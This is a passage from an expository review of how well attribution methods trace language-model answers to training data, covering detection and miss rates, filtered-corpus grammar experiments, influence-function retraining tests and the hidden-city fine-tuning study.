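Recall@10 is a fairly weak test of whether a method can tell the original source from a look-alike, because both can fit in the top ten. Requiring a valid source in first place is stricter. For direct questions to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the best text search put a valid source in the top ten 43% of the time and in first place 12.5% of the time, compared with 78% and 60% for the trained network. These results are consistent with look-alikes often outranking the original in a text search, but counting how often this happens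 would be better evidence.

The success rates may be low partly because they include wrong answers, which may have no supporting document to find. The researchers describe no step that removes them. Indirect questions are harder for the model as well as for the search, so the 17.7% success rate on those questions may be well below the detection rate for correct answers.

### How often the methods miss

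The next table collects the results that come closest to detection rates. The likelihood ratios in the last column assume no false alarms.

| Method and test | Source found | Source missed | Highest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on real facts, top 10 (Chang and colleagues) | 84.5% | 15.5% | 6.5 |
| Trained network on invented facts, direct questions, top 10 (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier) | 77.2% | 22.8% | 4.4 |
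| EK-FAC on real facts, smaller model, top 500 (Ruis and colleagues) | 55% | 45% | 2.2 |
| TrackStar on real facts, top 10 (Chang and colleagues) | 51.5% | 48.5% | 2.1 |
| EK-FAC on real facts, larger model, top 500 (Ruis and colleagues) | 30% | 70% | 1.4 |
| Trained network on invented facts, indirect questions, top 10 (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier) | 17.7% | 82.3% | 1.2 |
| Best text search on invented facts, indirect questions, top 10 (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier) | 12.0% | 88.0% | 1.1 |

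The miss rates range from about 16% to 88%. Some misses probably occurred because the searched data had no source or the model gave a wrong answer, so the true rates may be lower. But no method comes near the 5% miss rate needed for a likelihood ratio of 20. Someone who begins at even odds should put the probability of inference at no more than about 87% after a failed BM25 search and about 67% after a failed TrackStar search.

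These rates may not apply to frontier models, the most capable systems at any given time. The invented articles had to be picked out from only a few thousand others and their rewritten versions, whereas a frontier model's training data may contain billions of documents. The researchers also trained the model on the invented articles three times, at the end of training, which may leave clearer traces than training on a page once, early on. Both differences would make sources harder to find in a frontier model.

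Larger models could raise or lower the rates. Influence methods will miss fewer sources of factual answers if influential passages continue to state the fact more often as models grow. But direct sources may rank even lower if larger models draw more on abstractly related text, as Grosse and colleagues observed.

The tests also cover short facts and single grammatical choices, while people usually suspect novel inference in long solutions and proofs. These studies did not measure how often a method finds a known source for a whole argument, which a model could assemble from several documents. Measuring that rate for a frontier model would require planting such sources in its training data, which only the company that trains the model can do.

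## Tests in which the direct source is known to be missing

Detection rates describe how attribution behaves when a model recalls an answer. Interpreting a weak or diffuse signal also requires knowing how attribution behaves when a model infers an answer that no training document states. Researchers have created such cases by deleting every example of a pattern before training, or by training a model on clues to a fact but not on the fact itself.

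### Grammar without examples

In *Filtered Corpus Training Shows that Language Models can Generalize from Indirect Evidence* (2024), Patil, Jumelet and colleagues made 15 filtered versions of a corpus of about 3 million Wikipedia sentences, removing one grammatical construction from each, and trained new models on every version. They tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

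One filter targeted pairs such as "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" and "A sketch of lights don't appear". The verb must agree with "sketch", although the nearest noun is the plural "lights". The filter removed sentences in which a phrase such as "of lights" modifies the subject. A model could still learn from other sentences that verbs agree with their subjects, and from objects ("She drew a sketch of lights") that "sketch" is the main noun. By combining the two, it could choose the correct sentence in each pair without having seen the construction.

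Patil and colleagues trained 160 models with about 67 million weights each. Half were Transformers, the design behind current language models, and half were LSTMs, an older design. Filtering a construction out of the training data lowered accuracy on it by an average of 4.6 percentage points for the Transformers and 5.4 for the LSTMs, according to *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis that includes the study. The researchers conclude that models can learn grammar from indirect evidence.

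The small averages make the models look somewhat better than they were. On three of the 15 constructions, the Transformers trained on the full corpus scored only 33%, 47% and 53%, where guessing gives 50%. If a model never learned a construction, removing the examples can barely lower its accuracy. Accuracy also measures only which sentence the model finds more probable, not how much more probable. Patil and colleagues found that filtering generally narrowed the gap between the two probabilities, so the models became less certain even where they still chose correctly.

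Misra and Mahowald (2024) ran a stricter test in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*. They studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally can't precede a plural noun. They detected 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words, in about 0.02% of its sentences. To pass, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to each of four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days", so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without the detected examples scored 47%. Direct examples helped, but the models learned much of the pattern without them.

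### Made-up words

Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, added evidence instead of removing it. They put sentences with invented words into a corpus of 16 million words and varied how closely those sentences resembled the test. If "wug" stands for an invented word, a model had to prefer "wug has devoted herself" to "wug has devoted himself" after training on one of these sentences:

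| Evidence | Training sentence |
|---|---|
| Direct | wug has devoted herself |
| Same structure, different words | wug is painting herself |
| Different structure | wug judges her work |

The models saw evidence for each of seven grammatical patterns up to 100 times. They learned from direct evidence, though more slowly for some patterns than others. For certain patterns, they failed to learn even from sentences with the same structure, and they rarely learned from sentences with a different structure.

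These results are compatible with the filtering experiments. A model trained without "a sketch of lights" as a subject can still draw on a huge number of other sentences that show agreement, all with familiar words, but it has at most 100 sentences from which to learn the gender of a new word like "wug". Oba and colleagues also used much less training text, in settings they describe as small-scale. Their direct condition doesn't require inference, because the training sentence is identical to the correct test sentence and a model could have memorised it.

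### What filters leave behind

The contrast led Sindlinger and colleagues to ask whether models in the filtering experiments had generalised, or whether leftover word associations had kept their accuracy somewhat above chance. In one BLiMP pair, the model must choose whether "a lot of patients who can sell some couch" investigated "themselves" or "itself". A filter can remove every sentence with this structure and still leave thousands in which "themselves" follows "patients". A model could then choose correctly without working out which noun the pronoun refers to.

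Filters can also miss direct examples. Misra and Mahowald's detector found 17 of the 18 examples in a final hand-labelled sample. To test whether missed examples could explain the result, they assumed that 300 remained, replaced 300 real examples with scrambled phrases such as "a ninety whopping pages", and trained new models. If a few hundred examples could teach a construction, these models should have learned the scrambled one, but the results hardly changed. Simple models that predict each word from only the one or three words before it scored 0% on the real construction, so very short word sequences don't explain the 47% either.

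The breadth of the filter matters as much as its accuracy, because how much inference a researcher finds depends partly on which sentences count as direct sources. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences with words such as "himself" or "herself", model accuracy on "The boy hurt himself" fell to the level of guessing. Patil and colleagues used narrower filters for such pronouns. One removed sentences with them only where a relative clause modified the subject, and kept sentences such as "Mary's brother hurt himself". A correct answer under that filter shows that a model extended a rule to a new structure, whereas under the broad filter the model would have to learn the rule without seeing the pronouns used in that way at all.

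### The Yale study

The filtering experiments show that indirect evidence exists but do not locate it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues, in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, used influence functions to look for it. They used the same 15 constructions and trained five Transformers, which differed only in their starting weights, on a sample of 2.44 million sentences from the same Wikipedia corpus.

For each construction, they measured how strongly a model preferred the grammatical sentence in a pair:

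margin = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))

This loss gives most weight to difficult pairs. A pair with a margin of 0 has a weight of 0.5, while one with a margin of 4, which the model already gets right with confidence, has a weight of 0.02. The researchers used EK-FAC to estimate each training sentence's influence on the average loss, and adjusted the estimates for the size of the sentence's gradient. They then excluded the direct examples the filters had found and took the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus.

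To test whether these sentences mattered, the researchers removed them and retrained each model with the same starting weights and data order. For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. All accuracy figures come from test pairs not used to calculate the scores.

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for all 15 constructions and in all five models. The additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table lists seven of the constructions, with an example pair for each.

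| Test pair | Accuracy with the full corpus | Without random sentences | Without influential indirect sentences | Without 60,000 direct examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dress crumples", not "The dresses crumples" | 92.6% | 93.1% | 89.9% | 92.3% |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", not "don't appear" | 90.1% | 90.1% | 80.4% | 90.0% |
| "Jeffrey's sons are insulted by Tina", not "are smiled by Tina" | 86.9% | 86.6% | 80.8% | 84.0% |
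| "Only Bill would ever complain", not "Even Bill would ever complain" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 42.0% | Not tested |
| "No man has revealed more than 5 forks", not "at least 5 forks" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 40.1% | 71.3% |
| "Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer", not "suffers" | 73.6% | 76.5% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized", not "It's herself criticized Karen" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 6.3% | Not tested |

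The effect was specific to each construction. Removing the indirect evidence for a construction lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 points, but removing the evidence for a different construction lowered it by only 0.3. Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the effect. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest changed accuracy by less than 5 points for 14 of the 15 constructions.

The largest losses are the hardest to interpret. A model that has learned nothing about a construction should score around 50%, but accuracy on "It's herself who Karen criticized" fell to 6.3%, so the retrained models consistently preferred the wrong sentence. Removing the sentences that push a model towards the right answer leaves those that push it towards the wrong one. After the removal, accuracy was below 50% for five constructions, three of which the models had barely learned beforehand. Dai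 and colleagues suggest that in such cases the removal may only have shifted preferences for the fixed wording of the test sentences. The fall from 90% to 80% on "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" is better evidence about grammar, because the models had learned that construction well.

### Broad influence with direct sources present

The Yale results show that a broad influence pattern can be real. A long list of low scores could be mostly noise, but if removing the whole group lowers accuracy, the group must have contained useful evidence. For two constructions, the researchers also tried removing only the top 20,000 sentences, and found that the sentences ranked from 20,001 to 60,000 still mattered. For pairs such as "those horses" and "that horses", the additional loss was 5.4 points after removing 20,000 sentences and 8.6 after removing 60,000. For pairs such as "The dress crumples",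 the losses were 1.9 and 3.2 points.

However, all five models had trained on direct examples, so the same pattern doesn't show that direct sources were absent. Direct examples made up at most 34.1% of the top 60,000 sentences for any construction, with a median of 5.7%, but their share was much higher at the very top of some rankings.

| Test pair | Direct share of the top 100 | Top 1,000 | Top 10,000 | Top 60,000 | Whole corpus |
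|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There aren't many lights darkening", not "all lights" | 90.0% | 60.9% | 31.1% | 14.9% | 1.17% |
| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", not "don't appear" | 71.0% | 51.5% | 41.6% | 34.1% | 18.30% |
| "Carl cures those horses", not "that horses" | 24.8% | 17.9% | 8.3% | 3.8% | 0.47% |
| "Only Bill would ever complain", not "Even Bill would ever complain" | 11.4% | 6.5% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.09% |

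For the pair about lights darkening, someone who read the top 100 sentences would conclude that the model had learned the construction from direct examples, while someone who sampled the top 60,000 would mostly find related text. The corpus contained about 28,600 direct examples of this construction, but roughly 70% of them ranked below the top 60,000. For "Only Bill would ever complain", even the top 100 consisted mostly of indirect evidence, although the corpus contained about 2,000 direct examples.

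Some sentences counted as indirect are very close to the test sentences. The filter for "those horses" removed such phrases only if the noun appeared on a list of BLiMP words. The sentence "It is not positioned to compete with those products" therefore counted as indirect evidence, although it shows the same pattern with a different noun. Dai and colleagues didn't check a sample of the indirect sentences by hand, so the share of direct sources may be higher than the table suggests. This matters less where the filter removed a whole structure. For the pair about patients and the couch, one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has a similar pronoun but no relative clause.

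In the five constructions with enough direct examples for a comparison, removing 60,000 of them did less damage than removing the 60,000 influential indirect sentences. This doesn't show that direct sources matter less, because the researchers chose the direct examples at random and the indirect ones for their high scores. They also left between 13% and 87% of the direct examples in the corpus, and these could make up for the loss, as with the 100 copies of a page in the earlier example.

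Calculating influence scores in models trained on the filtered corpora would show what attribution looks like when direct examples are missing. A diffuse signal would be evidence of inference only if the scores were more diffuse in those models than in models trained on the full corpora. The Yale scores are adjusted for gradient size, so they can be used to find which sentences ranked highest but not to tell whether influence was weak in nats.

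### Facts that no document states

Grammar is an awkward test of inference because any large corpus contains many sentences with similar structure. Researchers have more control when they use an invented fact. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can infer a hidden fact from clues scattered across many training examples. The motivation was safety, because a developer who deletes dangerous information from the training data may leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it.

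In one task, the researchers hid Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos behind names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances and directions between these places and known cities. In one example, City 50337 was 16,900 km from Sydney. A single distance places the city on a circle, so no single distance example identifies it. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't simply name a neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match figures from pretraining.

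They repeated the fine-tuning ten times, each with 25,225 examples, or 5,045 for each hidden place. On new distances to faraway cities, the models were wrong by an average of 283 km. They did worse on nearby cities, whose distances were unlike any in the fine-tuning data. The researchers then asked the models to identify City 50337, name its country and say what people ate there. The models consistently did better than a baseline that measured how often the models gave the same answers to shuffled questions. The baseline matters because a model that says "Paris" about every hidden city would be right one time in five.

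The models apparently worked out the locations during fine-tuning, not when they answered. A model that had not trained on the examples essentially failed at the task when the researchers put up to 200 of them in its prompt and didn't let it write out its reasoning. The fine-tuned models therefore probably didn't recall individual distances and combine them while answering.

The other tasks asked models to infer a coin's bias from single tosses, to define a function from input-output pairs, to identify a mixture of two functions, and to find hidden values of 0 or 1 from sums. Models did better than the baselines on all of them, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 where the researchers compared the two. But the ability was unreliable; GPT-3.5, for example, failed to learn some of the functions.

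An accurate attribution method should find a weak and diffuse signal for the hidden city. Deleting one of the 5,045 examples about City 50337 would hardly affect the answer, because the others would still determine its location. But a model trained on 5,045 reworded statements that City 50337 is Paris could produce much the same signal while only recalling the fact. Reading the influential examples would distinguish the two cases, because the distance examples don't identify the city as Paris. A text search for "City 50337" would also work here, because the name occurs nowhere else.

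Calculating influence scores requires access to a model's weights. OpenAI hasn't released the weights of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so outsiders can't calculate scores for the main experiments. The researchers repeated the task with hidden 0s and 1s on Llama 3, whose weights are public, so attribution would be possible there.

Real facts are harder to withhold because a model may be able to guess them. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Christoph and colleagues found in 2025 that models sometimes answered correctly even when no training sentence mentioned both parts of the fact. Christoph's group attributed this to a general preference for certain answers and to transfer from related facts. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite other retraining studies, in which removing or anonymising mentions of people and places suppressed the learning of facts.

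### Withholding the answer and removing groups

Removing an answer's direct sources from the training data largely rules out recall, whereas a low attribution score leaves recall possible and, at current detection rates, often quite likely. Suppose a researcher tries to remove all the direct sources for 100 answers but misses a source for 5 of them, and the trained model still gets 60 right. At most 5 of those can be recall. If each question has 20 equally plausible options, guessing would account for about another 5, which leaves about 50 inferences. The researcher can make this calculation without influence scores, by checking samples and using baselines to estimate how many sources the filter missed and how often a model would guess correctly.

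Removing a group of documents from the training data shows whether an answer depends on their combined effect, even if each sentence is too weak or too repetitive to matter individually. To show inference, though, the researcher has to know whether the group contains direct sources. If it does, and the answer disappears when the group is removed, the model may have been recalling the answer.

Misra and Mahowald combined the two approaches. They removed all the detected examples like "a beautiful five days", and also sentences such as "a few days is all we need" and "6 months is a long time", in which a plural quantity behaves like a singular noun. The correct phrases became 36.5% less likely on average. In a control, removing much more text at random had a smaller effect. The result is good evidence that the models inferred the construction partly from these related phrases, because the direct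 examples were already gone. Removing the related phrases had less effect when the direct examples stayed in the corpus.

The researchers also removed phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine", which have almost the same word order as the construction, but this had almost no further effect. Text that closely resembles an answer may contribute less to it than text that shares an underlying rule, so a researcher who used resemblance to choose which groups of text to remove could easily have chosen the wrong ones. Researchers can use influence scores to find better groups, as they did in the Yale study, and can then test those groups by retraining.

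Retraining takes a lot of computation even for small models. Dai and colleagues spent about 190 hours of computing on L40S graphics chips to calculate their scores, and about 5,700 hours on faster H100 chips to train the models they used to test those scores. Comparing one group with one random control on five models takes ten training runs. If computation grows with the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text processed, a single run for a model with 7 billion weights and 1 trillion tokens would take about 40,000 times as much computation as one of theirs. The hours would grow by less because larger runs use chips more efficiently, but most researchers would still be unable to do ten such runs for one question.

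Withholding answers can require far fewer runs, because one filtered corpus can leave out the sources for many facts at once. Sindlinger and colleagues needed only two models per corpus to test hundreds of facts. But the removals can interfere with one another. For example, the absence of Warsaw made Prague an easier choice. The filter also has to find paraphrases, translations and tables in a much larger corpus, and a developer has to choose the facts before training begins.

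Fine-tuning on invented facts avoids most of these difficulties. The hidden-city task needed only 25,225 short examples per model, and the invented names made it easy to ensure that no direct source existed. But the task tests what a model can infer from thousands of similar clues during a short final stage of training. An answer inferred during pretraining may depend on a few clues that appeared much earlier, among billions of unrelated documents.
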